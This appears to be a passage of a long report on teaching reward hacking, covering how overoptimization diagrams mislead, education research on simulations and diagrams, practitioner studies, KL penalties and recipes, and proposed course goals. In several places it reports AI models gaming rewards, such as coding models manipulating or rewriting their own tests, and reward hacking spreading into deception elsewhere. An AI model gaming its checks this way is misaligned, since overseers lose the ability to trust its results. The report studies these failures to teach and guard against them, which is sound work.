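| Version of the line-graph experiment | Students | Average score, features in the story | Average score, other features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story with highlighted graph | 18 | 2.63 | 0.87 |
| Story without highlighting | 29 | 2.48 | 1.79 |
| More specific instructions | 21 | 3.26 | 1.80 |

In all three versions, students expected newcomers to notice what the story had taught them to notice. The effect was weaker without the highlighting, with a gap of 0.7 points instead of 1.8. Xiong and colleagues also report the effect in a fourth experiment, which used a bar graph and 17 students. The samples were small, and the students had only read a short story. Experts with years of experience might be worse at setting their knowledge aside or, if they have taught, they might have learned what confuses people.

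The curse of knowledge could help explain why teachers leave the six beliefs uncorrected, though it doesn't make any of them more likely. A lecturer who has studied the original gold-model plots may almost see their caveats in the simplified drawing. The highlighting result suggests that the problem is worse for someone who has just looked at an annotated version. This is also an inference, since nobody seems to have asked alignment teachers what they expect students to see.

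### What simplicity is good for

Teachers have good reasons to draw one clean curve. People can hold only a limited amount of information in mind at once, and according to cognitive load theory, they learn less when irrelevant details use up that capacity. A beginner still learning what a reward model is would probably struggle with a plot that has separate curves for several reward models and two optimization methods. The theory has difficulties, as Menendez notes. Researchers usually measure mental effort by asking people to rate it, and a low rating could mean that the lesson was easy or that the learner wasn't paying attention.

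Simple pictures can also make it easier to apply a lesson elsewhere. In an experiment by Goldstone and Son, adults learned about complex systems from a simulation of ants looking for food. Some saw detailed ants and fruit, while others saw dots and patches. Both groups learned the ant example equally well, but those who saw dots did better on a very different problem with the same principle. Similarly, children who counted dots did better than children who counted pictures of animals.

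In other experiments, detail helped. In one that Menendez cites, people who learned a type of arithmetic from a picture with concrete, relevant details were better at applying it to new cases than people who learned from an abstract picture. In a genetics lesson for undergraduates, a detailed family-tree diagram also led to better transfer than sparse or abstract versions. Starting with a concrete picture and gradually replacing it with abstract ones seems to work better than using only abstract ones. The mixed results make sense if relevant details help and irrelevant ones distract, but a teacher may not know in advance which details are relevant.

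The single-curve diagram probably helps beginners understand and remember that a rising score can hide falling quality. It may also help them recognize the problem in an unfamiliar system. But in the ant experiment, the principle that people carried over applied to the new problem. With reward hacking, the general point about flawed proxies applies to a coding agent that can edit its own tests, while the curve's smooth hump may not. A plain drawing could encourage students to transfer both.

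Visual guidance also tends to help less as people learn more. In a field study of eighth-grade chemistry students, color coding helped those with low pretest scores but not those with high scores. This is probably because people who know a subject spend more time looking at the relevant parts of a picture without any help, as eye-tracking studies have found. Extra colors and arrows can even hinder them by adding information they don't need but still have to process. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. Menendez considers the role of prior knowledge surprisingly robust, given how differently studies measure it.

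These findings are mostly about added guidance, so they don't prove that experts learn less from plain diagrams. Some of the evidence on plainness itself comes from children. After a lesson on metamorphosis, younger elementary-school children learned more from detailed pictures, while older ones generalized more from plain ones. If anything, this contradicts the simple rule that beginners need plain pictures. Still, an engineer who has trained several models already knows the main lesson of the single curve, that proxies can fail. The details the drawing omits, such as the spread between runs and the units on the horizontal axis, would probably be more useful to that engineer than to a beginner.

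Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, and many were earning course credit in introductory psychology. Engineers who look at training curves every day may be much less likely to take a sketch literally. But experts can misread graphs too. In three preregistered, randomized experiments reported in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results*, Zhang, Heck and colleagues (2023) found that even experts confused the precision of an average with the predictability of individual outcomes. An experienced engineer could make the same mistake by expecting the next training run to follow the smooth average of many runs.

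## What people learn from simulations, and how misconceptions are corrected

The curves in a simulation of reward hacking follow rules that the simulation's author wrote. Students can change the settings and watch the curves respond, which can feel more like running an experiment than looking at a drawing. They often struggle to work out a simulation's rules from what they see, and they can keep wrong ideas despite a lot of contrary evidence.

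### What the Oakland demonstration computes

*Reward Hacking Demo*, from Oakland University, works much like best-of-n sampling, with a harder search further right along the horizontal axis. The optimizer's score for each candidate response is

(1 − α) × proxy + α × verified − λ × shift penalty

The proxy is the output of one simulated reward model, or the lower of two outputs if the student turns on the "ensemble" defense. It over-rewards length, flattery and "pattern hacks". Raising α gives more weight to a verified reward, and raising λ strengthens a penalty that stands in for the KL penalty used in real training.

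Like the teaching diagram, the demo plots the proxy reward of the selected response and its true quality. It adds a third curve, called the oracle, which is the true quality the optimizer would achieve if it could search for true quality directly. This helps students see that the problem is what the optimizer searches for, not how hard it searches.

The demo's hidden true quality score rewards correctness and penalizes sycophancy and hacky patterns. The author therefore chose to make flattery raise the proxy score and lower true quality, and the sizes of those two effects determine how the true quality line moves.

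A simulation's author can make true quality rise or fall under optimization just by changing how the simulation grades responses, as a simple model shows. Suppose every response has a correctness score and a flattery score, which are independent and follow bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy reward is the sum of the two scores, and true quality is correctness minus a penalty multiplied by flattery. With 100 candidates, the response with the highest proxy reward averages about 1.8 on each score. If the penalty is 0.5, its true quality averages about 0.9, compared with 0 for a random response. If the penalty is 2, its true quality averages about −1.8. The optimizer selects the same responses in both cases because the penalty doesn't affect the proxy.

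Neither penalty produces a hump, because the true line in this model never changes direction. To make the line rise and then fall, an author would have to add something else, such as a ceiling on correctness.

Whether the defenses work also depends on the author's choices. With a penalty of 2, the true line in the simple model rises again if a perfect check of correctness gets more than half the weight in the optimizer's score. Taking the lower of two reward models' scores helps only if the author gave the models different flaws, so it changes nothing if both overrate flattery equally.

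The decline a student sees therefore follows from the author's assumptions and is not evidence of how language models behave. The demo's stated purpose is only to illustrate how the two lines can separate, and it does that well. But the sliders also encourage students to look for where quality peaks and which defense works best, and what they find applies only to the demo's invented rules.

### When a simulation exposes a wrong model

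Simulations can correct a misconception if their rules are more accurate than the student's beliefs. *Constraints From Simulation Improve Experiential Outcomes in Laboratory Environment* (Bale, Day and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a first-year physics lab in Canada. Pairs of students measured the period of a pendulum released from 10 degrees and from 20 degrees. The wider swing takes slightly longer, though a common simplification treats the two periods as equal. The researchers put the difference at about 1%, while the standard formula gives about 0.6%.

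Researchers randomly assigned the pairs to a physical pendulum or a simulated one. In the end, 78% of the simulation groups measured precisely enough to detect the difference, compared with 52% of the physical-pendulum groups. If those percentages refer to the roughly 100 groups in the final-round analysis, the 26-point gap has a margin of error of about 18 points.

Bale and colleagues mainly credit a restriction in the simulation. Students with a physical pendulum tended to start the stopwatch as they released it, and then spent their time trying to synchronize the two actions. In the simulation, the same mouse controlled the pendulum and the timer, so students had to set the pendulum swinging first and start timing later. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it separately, which they could have done by requiring students with real pendulums to wait before timing.

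More careful timing mattered because the difference between the two periods is small. Suppose a pendulum has a period of 2 seconds, each timing has a random error of 0.1 seconds, and students time 10 swings in each of five trials. The difference is about 1.8 times its uncertainty, which the course treats as inconclusive. Timing 20 swings per trial raises the ratio to 3.6, which counts as a clear difference.

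None of this would have helped if the programmer had used the simplified formula. The two simulated periods would have been identical, and better measurements would only have made the students more confident in a wrong answer. The simulation groups were also more confident in their results than the groups with real pendulums. That confidence was reasonable because the simulated pendulum behaved correctly, but students can't tell from the screen whether a simulation is accurate.

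In *Teaching Physics (and Some Computation) Using Intentionally Incorrect Simulations*, Cox, Junkin and colleagues want students to recognize that simulations are "only as good as the physics behind them". A teacher using a reward-hacking demo could similarly ask students which rule makes the true line fall.

Across subjects, students seem to learn about as much from simulations as from hands-on work, and sometimes more. Bale and colleagues cite a review in which 89% of studies found that students in simulated or remote labs learned at least as much as those in traditional ones. The National Research Council's *Learning Science Through Computer Games and Simulations* (2011) found promising evidence that simulations improve understanding of scientific concepts, but little or no evidence that they help with several other goals of science teaching. In *A Study on Science Achievement and Motivation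 Using Computer-based Simulations*, sixth graders who used simulations did about as well as those who did hands-on experiments.

The order of activities may also matter. In Smith and Puntambekar's (2010) *Examining the Combination of Physical and Virtual Experiments*, middle school students who used real pulleys before simulated ones outperformed those who did the reverse. This may be because handling real pulleys first helps students notice what a simulation leaves out.

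### Working out the rules

A student could play with the Oakland demo for some time without understanding what produces its curves. *Scientific Discovery Learning with Computer Simulations of Conceptual Domains* (de Jong and van Joolingen, 1998) reviews research on students who change a simulation's inputs, watch the outputs and try to infer the underlying model. Comparisons with ordinary teaching gave mixed results. An economics simulation improved learning, while two studies of electric circuits found no difference. In a study of Newtonian mechanics, students who had only an unstructured simulation did worse than students who had a tutorial.

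The review traces these disappointing results to difficulties at every stage of an experiment. In one study, students wrongly kept their hypothesis in 56% of the cases where an experiment had contradicted it. In others, students often changed variables that had nothing to do with the hypothesis they were testing, and as few as 22% of their experiments were effective. When 179 students used a simulation of a flu epidemic, they tried to rule out a hypothesis in only about one case in six. Between 35% and 63% of people also misread their results at least once, depending on the rule they were studying.

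Another common problem is what researchers call the engineering approach, in which students try to produce a good outcome rather than understand the model. The Oakland demo displays a "hack rate", so a student could easily treat it as a game and turn on every defense to lower the rate, without learning which defense worked or why.

De Jong and van Joolingen found three kinds of help promising. Two were setting specific assignments and making background information available while students use the simulation, since providing it only beforehand seems to do little good. The third, introducing a model in stages, helped in some studies, though probably only when the full model was complicated enough to need it. They considered the evidence too thin to judge several other ideas, such as giving students hints about experiments or tools for making predictions. In a later paper, van Joolingen writes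 that studies have found no benefit to learners from free exploration, but that supported discovery has been effective.

Results also depend on how researchers test learning. In several of the studies in the 1998 review, students got better at controlling a simulated system or predicting what it would do, but did not improve as much at explaining it. Someone who uses a reward-hacking demo might similarly learn to expect a decline on the right side of the graph without being able to say what causes it. That person would have little basis for judging whether a different system would decline too.

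### Watching a curve move

A lecturer could also animate the single-curve diagram, with both lines growing from left to right. But Tversky, Morrison and Betrancourt (2002) concluded in *Animation* that animation rarely teaches complex systems better than equivalent still pictures do. Most of the apparent successes they reviewed came from unequal comparisons. In a lesson on Pythagoras's theorem, for example, students who saw a continuous animation did better than those who saw still pictures, but the animation also showed intermediate steps that the pictures left out.

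In other studies, only the animation group could interact with the material or make predictions, and either activity can help learning without animation. When college students learned about computer algorithms, predicting the outcome from still pictures helped as much as watching an animation. Tversky and colleagues treat prediction as an established aid to learning, a stronger view than de Jong and van Joolingen took of prediction tools four years earlier.

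Animation may have a poor record for two reasons. It can move too fast for people to see what matters. Painters drew the legs of galloping horses incorrectly for generations, until photography froze the motion. People also tend to think of a continuous process as a series of steps, so a row of still pictures may match their understanding better. They can also look back at still pictures and compare them. Novices who saw animated weather maps mostly noticed what stood out visually and missed the causes of the weather.

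One study in the review included a delayed test, which is fairly unusual in this literature. Students learned to use a computer help system from an animation or written instructions. The animation group finished training faster but took longer on the test. A week later, the animation group's performance had declined and the text group's had improved. Tversky and colleagues report that the experimenters attributed the difference to students processing the text more deeply.

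The review was selective, and a later meta-analysis by Berney and Bétrancourt is more favorable to animation. According to *Simulation and symbolic thinking in equations representing change*, it found a small but statistically significant advantage over still graphics. The advantage was significant for pictures that resemble real objects, so it may not extend to an animated graph. Animations also worked best with no accompanying text, which is a problem for the teaching diagram because its lower line needs some explanation. Menendez also notes evidence that moving pictures can work better than still ones, but says the effect depends on how learners interact with them.

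Animating the hump-shaped curve could even strengthen the belief that developers would have plenty of time to notice a decline, because the class would watch the curve fall slowly. No study seems to have tested this.

### Evidence that people explain away

Showing students a counterexample may not correct a belief about reward hacking, because people have many ways to avoid changing their minds. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) describes seven responses to data that contradict a theory, and only one is to change the theory. The other six protect it, for example by ignoring, rejecting or reinterpreting the data. Someone who believes that every training run has one peak could see a run that falls and recovers, and attribute the recovery to noise.

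People sometimes learn from data that contradict their beliefs. In *Data-Driven Belief Revision in Children and Adults*, Masnick, Klahr and Knowles had children aged 9 to 11 and college-aged adults experiment with pendulums to find out what affects the period. In the first study, most of the adults and several of the children used the evidence to revise their ideas. However, few students can repeat a surprising training run as easily as they can remeasure a pendulum's period.

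### A diagram with a deliberate mistake

Another approach is to show students a wrong diagram and ask them to find the error. *Enhancing Conceptual Knowledge of Energy in Biology with Incorrect Representations* (2018) tested this with 304 ninth graders at German secondary schools. The students studied a diagram of energy flowing through a forest, from the sun to a tree, a mouse and an owl. Two of the three groups saw an extra arrow from organisms in the soil back to the tree. The arrow reflected two common misconceptions, that plants get energy from the soil and that ecosystems recycle energy.

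One group had to find the mistake in a diagram and explain it. A second group's diagram had the mistake circled, so they only had to explain it. A third group described a correct diagram. All three groups first saw a presentation with the information they needed. They took an 18-question test two weeks before the lesson and again immediately after it. The table shows the average improvement for students with usable scores.

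| Diagram | Students | Average gain in questions |
|---|---|---|
| Error not marked | 96 | 2.07 |
| Error not marked, student found and explained it | 11 | 4.64 |
| Error not marked, student did not | 85 | 1.74 |
| Error circled | 93 | 2.82 |
| Error circled, student explained it | 28 | 4.11 |
| Error circled, student did not | 65 | 2.46 |
| Correct diagram | 99 | 2.44 |

The three full groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved (p = 0.09). In a second analysis, students with the circled error learned significantly more than those who had to find it, but neither group differed significantly from the one with the correct diagram. Students who explained the circled error improved more than those with the correct diagram. The published standard deviations look far too small and are probably standard errors. If so, the difference was about 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate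 effect.

The wrong diagram may not have caused the larger gains. Researchers assigned the diagrams at random, but whether students could explain the error depended on the students themselves. The correct-diagram group presumably also included students who would have spotted the mistake, and they might have learned just as much. In the circled group, the successful students started with higher scores. Prior knowledge alone probably doesn't explain their progress, because students with higher starting scores generally gained less. But they may have been more interested in the topic, and successful students in the other wrong-diagram group reported putting in more effort.

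When the error wasn't marked, about two-thirds of students picked out something that was correct. Many objected to the percentage on the arrow from the mouse to the owl because they misunderstood what it was a percentage of. Even when the arrow with the error was circled, students who gave unsatisfactory explanations most often accepted that plants get energy from the soil and disputed only the amount. Similarly, students warned that the single-curve diagram is "not quite accurate" might conclude that the peak should be a little further to the right and still believe that every run has one.

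The researchers advise against using a wrong diagram to introduce a topic, and want teachers to discuss the correct answer afterward. In the experiment, students heard the answer only after the final test, so the study may underestimate how well the method could work in an ordinary lesson. It had no follow-up test, so nobody knows whether the gains lasted. The researchers also worry that students might remember the wrong diagram and forget that it was wrong.

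### Stating a misconception and refuting it

A refutation text names a common misconception, says that it is wrong and explains why. For the forest diagram, it might say that many people think plants get some of their energy from the soil, but plants take in only water and minerals from soil and get their energy from sunlight. The text is meant to make readers think about both beliefs at once and notice the conflict. The background to the energy experiment cites several studies in which such texts improved learning, including one about energy. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how long the improvement lasts.

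A misleading picture may be harder to correct in words than a misleading sentence. The same researchers cite studies in which a picture and a text conflicted and students tended to remember the picture. If this applies to graphs, many students will probably remember a smooth hump better than a warning about sudden collapse, even if the warning is in the caption. It is probably safer to put the correction in a picture as well.

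### Putting several pictures side by side

Students can also compare several representations of the same thing. Menendez cites research in which several visualizations worked better than one, and describes a framework with three possible reasons. First, different representations can contain different information. Second, a specific representation can clarify an ambiguous one. For example, the sentence "the cat is by the dog" doesn't specify which side the cat is on, but a drawing shows it. Third, learners can work with several representations to learn what they have in common.

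The second of these seems especially relevant to the single-curve diagram. Adding a plot of an abrupt collapse beside it would show that not all declines are gradual. This is an inference from the framework, and whether the addition helped would depend on students connecting the two pictures.

Menendez also cites mathematics experiments in which people who learned from one abstract visualization were more likely to generalize than people who learned from several concrete ones. Several plots of reward hacking could likewise leave beginners with a collection of odd cases and no clear idea of what a proxy is.

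The complexity of the material may determine when an extra representation is worth including. *Making the invisible visible* (2013) had 69 participants experiment with light and color in a simulation, and tested whether adding representations of abstract objects to the concrete ones helped. Students could form the abstract concepts themselves when the material was simpler, but the paper concludes that they needed an explicit representation when it was more complex. True reward is also abstract, which is a reason to draw it, as both the teaching diagram and the Oakland demo do.

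## What machine-learning practitioners believe and do

There seems to be no published survey, interview study or experiment on how machine-learning practitioners expect true reward to change as optimization increases. In the closest studies, researchers asked practitioners about other safety concepts, watched them design rewards, or tested how well they read other kinds of plots. Practitioners' working habits are also evidence of what they believe, though engineers can share a habit for very different reasons.

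### Surveys and interviews

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and their interviews are the closest thing to direct testimony. The interviewees worked at AI labs and at startups that build the tasks and simulated software that labs use to train their models. They consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training task. One said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked".

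In the published remarks, practitioners describe reward hacking as a loophole in a particular task that someone has to find and close. None of them mentions a peak or a safe amount of training. This is only weak evidence that they don't picture a single curve, because the interviewers asked what makes a good task.

Several interviewees want a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. A minimum makes sense because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. But in the LeetCode experiments by Wu and Tang, hacking became dominant when honest solutions were scarce. If only one of 64 attempts solves a task honestly, one successful hack in the same batch gets as much reinforcement as that solution. Choosing tasks this way could favor hacking, a side effect Barber and Denain don't discuss.

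Larger surveys have covered other subjects. *Expert Survey* (2025) surveyed 53 specialists on which directions in AI reliability and security research were important and tractable, and *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on 17 interviews about the overall risk from AI. Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured how well 111 AI experts knew four safety concepts, which did not include reward hacking.

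A third of Field's respondents had at most heard of the alignment problem. The share was 58% for scalable oversight (supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) and 63% for instrumental convergence (the idea that systems with different goals would pursue similar subgoals, such as self-preservation). Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.

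Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and those already interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. If so, the typical researcher knows even less about these concepts than the respondents did. Many practitioners may never have seen the single-curve diagram, in which case it can't have shaped their intuitions. But reward hacking is also an everyday engineering problem, so people could know it well without knowing the more theoretical terms.

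Field also had respondents rate their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages about AI. Opinions shifted slightly toward concern, but not by enough to establish an effect. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per passage, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. One respondent complained that the writers of one passage "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints".

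In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, a team with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit reports that using reinforcement learning to get models to hack was harder than expected. The team suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to another.

Deng and colleagues describe "gut feelings" that many researchers share, but they cite no survey. Their example is the belief that hacking comes earlier with more attempts per problem. Someone could hold this belief about when hacking takes over without expecting a smooth rise and fall.

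### Practitioners designing rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly graduate students, design a proxy reward. They used it to train an agent in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's true score was the number of steps, out of 200, on which it wasn't hungry, but it could eat only when it wasn't thirsty.

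Participants assigned a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One participant gave −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only, and 1 for neither. The best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the ranking looks reasonable. An agent can collect up to 60 points this way over 200 steps, with a true score of zero.

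Fifty-three percent of participants submitted rewards that failed to encode the task in every layout of the grid. Most judged how good each state was on its own, and only 30% remarked on how rewards accumulate over time. They were experienced enough to know that an agent maximizes its total reward, but many didn't apply this when choosing reward values. Practitioners might similarly know that proxies fail but misjudge how a particular proxy will fail.

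Booth and colleagues found that the same reward function could work well under some training settings and badly under others. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by the true scores of the agents trained on them, then changed how heavily the agent discounted future rewards. The new ranking had almost nothing in common with the old one. Practitioners who test a proxy with one setup can therefore learn little about how it will behave with another. In a separate survey by the same researchers, 92% of 24 practitioners said they had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

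The study is a better test of reward design than of beliefs about overoptimization, because participants wrote rewards by hand for a tiny world and nobody asked them to predict an overoptimization curve.

### Practitioners reading plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether data scientists take plots at face value. They gave 11 people at a large technology company a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, along with plots explaining its predictions. The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise.

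| Problem | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Some high earners' ages replaced with the average, 38 | 4 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 |
| Working hours divided into arbitrary bands | 3 |
| Model trained on data from 1994 | 10 |
| Too few examples to show how to improve the model | 8 |

The questions made the last two problems fairly easy to spot. For example, the researchers directly asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data. Participants had to notice the other four themselves, and did so in 11 of 44 cases. Yet on average they rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw the odd spike at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

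In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, some saw plots with the labels rearranged to make the least important factors look the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model, but few voiced suspicions about the data, the model or the plotting tool, and on average they still thought the model was ready to use. More experienced participants were less likely to make this mistake.

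This makes it harder to assume that technical training protects people from misreading a simplified diagram. Still, Kaur and colleagues used output from real software, which participants had more reason to trust than a teaching sketch.

### Limits on KL divergence

Practitioners who believed in the single curve would have a reason to limit optimization. Aouad and colleagues describe a "consensus recipe" from research on overoptimization, in which developers keep any trained model within a fixed KL divergence of a reference model. A viewer of the diagram might similarly conclude that developers should stop optimizing before the peak.

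But engineers have other reasons to limit KL divergence. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two, neither of which requires a smooth hump. The limit keeps the model's answers close to those the reward model was trained on, and in a range where its language is known to be reasonable. It also restrains each update, because answers that were unlikely under the reference model have to bring enough extra reward to justify them.

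The history is also evidence against the idea that the diagram led practitioners to use KL penalties. Stiennon and colleagues used them in their 2020 summarization study, two years before Gao and colleagues published the curves that many lessons now simplify. However, the 2020 study also included a curve that rises and then falls. General concern about overoptimization could have encouraged both the penalty and the diagram.

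The penalty can be useful even when nobody is worried about a flawed reward. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), removing it from a standard training method made the model's errors increase during training when rewards were rare. The penalty in that experiment measured distance from a recent version of the same model, so its purpose was to keep updates stable. Regardless of the diagrams they saw as a student, an engineer who sees a run collapse without a penalty has a good reason to put it back.

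A KL limit protects less against a specific exploit than against general drift. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* explains that the limit restricts how far a model's behavior can change, but not in which direction. Suppose a model hacks in one attempt out of a thousand before training. A limit of 0.1 nats would let it hack in at most about 3.7% of attempts, but a limit of 2.8 nats would let it hack in half of them.

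### Recipes that drop the penalty

Practitioners agree less about the KL penalty when rewards are checked automatically. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) still describes the penalty as commonly added to this kind of training, while *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) sets it to zero, following work from 2025. The GLM-5 and Kimi K3 recipes that Lambert lists also leave it out.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu and colleagues give an influential reason for dropping the penalty that keeps a model close to its reference model. They argue that a learned reward model is reliable only near the answers it was trained on, but a rule-based check has no such limit. Dropping the penalty also saves the memory and computation needed to run the reference model. In their 2025 paper on a training recipe called DAPO, Yu and colleagues give a different reason, that a model learning to reason at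 length may need to move far from where it started.

The first argument is right that a program that compares a number with the correct answer won't become less accurate because the model's style has changed, but it doesn't cover loopholes. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes rewards from exact checks in mathematics or code as "reliable and not directly manipulable by the policy", yet in several of the coding experiments the models manipulated the tests themselves. Whether the description is right depends on what the model can access.

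Some teams deal with loopholes by fixing the setup. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers tested each submitted program in a separate environment, so that changes the model made to its own environment couldn't carry over. They also removed project history that might contain the solution. Another model then inspected the programs that passed, and any it classified as successful hacks received no reward. These measures target exploits and don't limit how far the model can move from its starting point. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that calls reward hacking "a practical daily issue", advises developers to record real measures of performance separately from the training reward.

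These practices seem to depend more on where the reward comes from than on a belief in one universal curve. Someone who expected every proxy to produce the same hump would have little reason to drop the KL limit just because a program had replaced the reward model. But engineers might believe in the hump for learned rewards and think that rewards checked by a program are immune. It isn't clear from their recipes whether they believe this, but if they do, they could be unprepared for a coding model that learns to rewrite its tests.

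### Early stopping and its idealized curve

Early stopping is an older habit that was taught with a very similar diagram. Developers train a neural network on one set of examples and regularly test it on another, the validation set. Prechelt writes in *Early Stopping* that most introductory papers on training neural networks contain a diagram in which the validation error falls smoothly to a single minimum and then rises. Turned upside down, this curve has the same shape as the true reward in the single-curve diagram.

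Prechelt then shows a real validation curve with 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400 (an epoch is one pass through the training examples). The lowest minimum is at epoch 205. Someone who followed the idealized diagram and stopped at the first increase would have stopped much too early. Prechelt adds that this curve isn't typical either, because some runs never improve on their first minimum.

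In practice, developers can wait to see whether the error recovers. One of Prechelt's rules stops training when the validation error is a certain percentage above its lowest value so far. If the lowest error was 9.5 and the limit is 2%, for example, training continues until the error exceeds 9.69. Another rule stops training after several increases in a row. Both keep the best version of the network found, so waiting too long wastes computing time but doesn't make the final network worse.

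Prechelt compared 14 versions of rules for stopping training early across 1,296 training runs. The fastest rule matched the best result from any rule in about 60% of runs, and the slowest did so in about 80%. Slower rules reduced the error by only about 4% on average and took about four times as long. In a run whose validation error had 16 local minima, stopping soon after the first deep one would have left the error only 1.1% higher.

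The idealized picture was wrong about the shape of the curve, but people who relied on it usually lost little. Amari, Murata and colleagues (1995) similarly concluded from theory that with very large datasets, early stopping gains little even if the developer knows the best moment to stop, though with less data it always helps on average. An engineer could sensibly stop early without believing in the smooth curve, because doing so takes little effort and is often useful.

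A misleading picture of reward hacking could do much more harm. In the coding run by Beigi and colleagues, for example, the gold score lost most of its peak value. Keeping the best version helps only if the developer can tell which one is best, and they can't do that with a flawed proxy.

### The U-shaped curve and double descent

The closest precedent for a debate about a machine-learning teaching diagram is the one about bias and variance. Bias is error from a model being too simple to capture the real pattern, and variance is error from its sensitivity to the particular examples in its training data. In the textbook diagram, bias falls and variance rises as a model becomes more complex. Their combined error forms a U-shaped curve, so the best model has intermediate complexity.

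In *Reconciling Modern Machine-Learning Practice and the Classical Bias–Variance Trade-Off* (2019), Belkin and colleagues showed that the error curve could continue beyond the U. In their experiments, error on new data peaked around the point where a model was just large enough to fit all its training examples exactly, then fell again in larger models, often below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent and reported it in neural networks and simpler methods, including groups of decision trees.

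One explanation is that a model at the peak can fit the data in very few ways, so it has to bend sharply to reach every noisy example. A larger model can fit the same examples in many ways, and training may produce a smoother fit.

In *Deep Double Descent* (2019), Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in larger, more modern networks, both as network size increased and as training continued. In some training runs, the test error fell, rose and fell again, particularly when some of the training labels were wrong.

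The same year, Brady Neal argued in the thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update* that the tradeoff doesn't always hold, for example in neural networks, and that textbooks and introductory courses should acknowledge this. In earlier experiments, Neal and colleagues had found that bias and variance could both fall as networks became wider.

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar challenged part of the new picture in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). They showed that, for several of the simpler methods, the horizontal axis combined two different ways of making a model larger. With decision trees, for example, researchers had first added leaves (the endpoints where a tree makes its predictions) to a single tree, and then added more trees. The second descent began when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

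Suppose, for example, that a tree's squared bias is 100 divided by its number of leaves, and its variance is the number of leaves divided by 100. Averaging several trees with independent errors divides the variance by the number of trees and leaves the bias unchanged.

| Leaves per tree | Trees | Total leaves | Squared bias | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
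| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The error falls, rises and falls again when plotted against the total number of leaves. But enlarging a single tree produces an ordinary U-shaped error curve, and adding trees lowers the error steadily. Real trees trained on the same data share some mistakes, so adding more would reduce the error less than it does here.

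Curth and colleagues also proposed a measure of how many parameters a model effectively uses on new examples. The double-descent curves they studied returned to more traditional shapes when plotted against that measure. Their analysis covers the simpler methods and doesn't explain away the results for deep networks.

The horizontal axis of the single-curve diagram has a similar problem. "Optimization pressure" can mean more training, more samples or a larger model, just as "complexity" can mean larger trees or more of them. Training steps and network size gave different results in the Riverraid experiments, and a plot that combined them could show turns that wouldn't appear if either were plotted alone.

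The parallel is imperfect, partly because true reward is much harder to measure than error on new data. Anyone who trained larger models could easily measure that error and discover that the U was incomplete, but a mistake in the reward-hacking picture could go unnoticed for longer. The two diagrams may also mislead in different directions. The U made large models look riskier than they often were, while the single curve could make a developer too cautious about a harmless proxy or too relaxed about a sudden collapse.

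The precedent is also weak evidence that teaching diagrams control what engineers do. Many engineers were already training networks large enough to memorize their data while textbooks still taught the U-shaped curve. Neal argued that the textbooks were inaccurate, which didn't require showing that the diagram had misled practitioners.

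## What a course on reward hacking should convey

A teacher can keep the single-curve diagram and still correct the beliefs it encourages by presenting it as one result among several and stating the conditions under which it holds. The goals, lesson, test questions and study proposed below draw on the evidence about reward hacking and about how people read diagrams, but nobody seems to have tried them with students.

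### Five learning goals

1. Name the axes and conditions of any overoptimization plot. Students should ask how the researchers measured optimization pressure, what scored the lower line, which proxy they used, and whether each line shows one run or an average.
2. List the possible shapes and their causes. The causes matter more than the list, because a student who has memorized five shapes still can't say which to expect from a new system.
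3. Expect runs to differ and some to jump. Two runs of the same recipe can start hacking at very different steps, and a smooth average can hide abrupt changes.
4. Know that the true reward is usually unseen. Developers can track the proxy at every step, but they typically have only occasional, imperfect checks of quality.
5. Know that effects may spread beyond the task. Models that learn to exploit a reward may also become more deceptive elsewhere.

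The first goal applies to written claims as well as graphs. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* examines the code behind a published paper that argued RLHF can unintentionally train models to mislead people. It reports that major bugs made the setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. After fixing the problems in one experiment, the reviewers found no evidence for the paper's claims, though they still accept that optimizing for human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead. A student who had learned to ask about conditions would want to know both the failed result and the remaining concern before citing the paper.

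The fifth goal rests mainly on Anthropic's study of production training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up on that study outside Anthropic's own training environments. They released their code, some model checkpoints and records of the models' attempts, so an advanced class could examine the behavior directly.

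### One lesson, step by step

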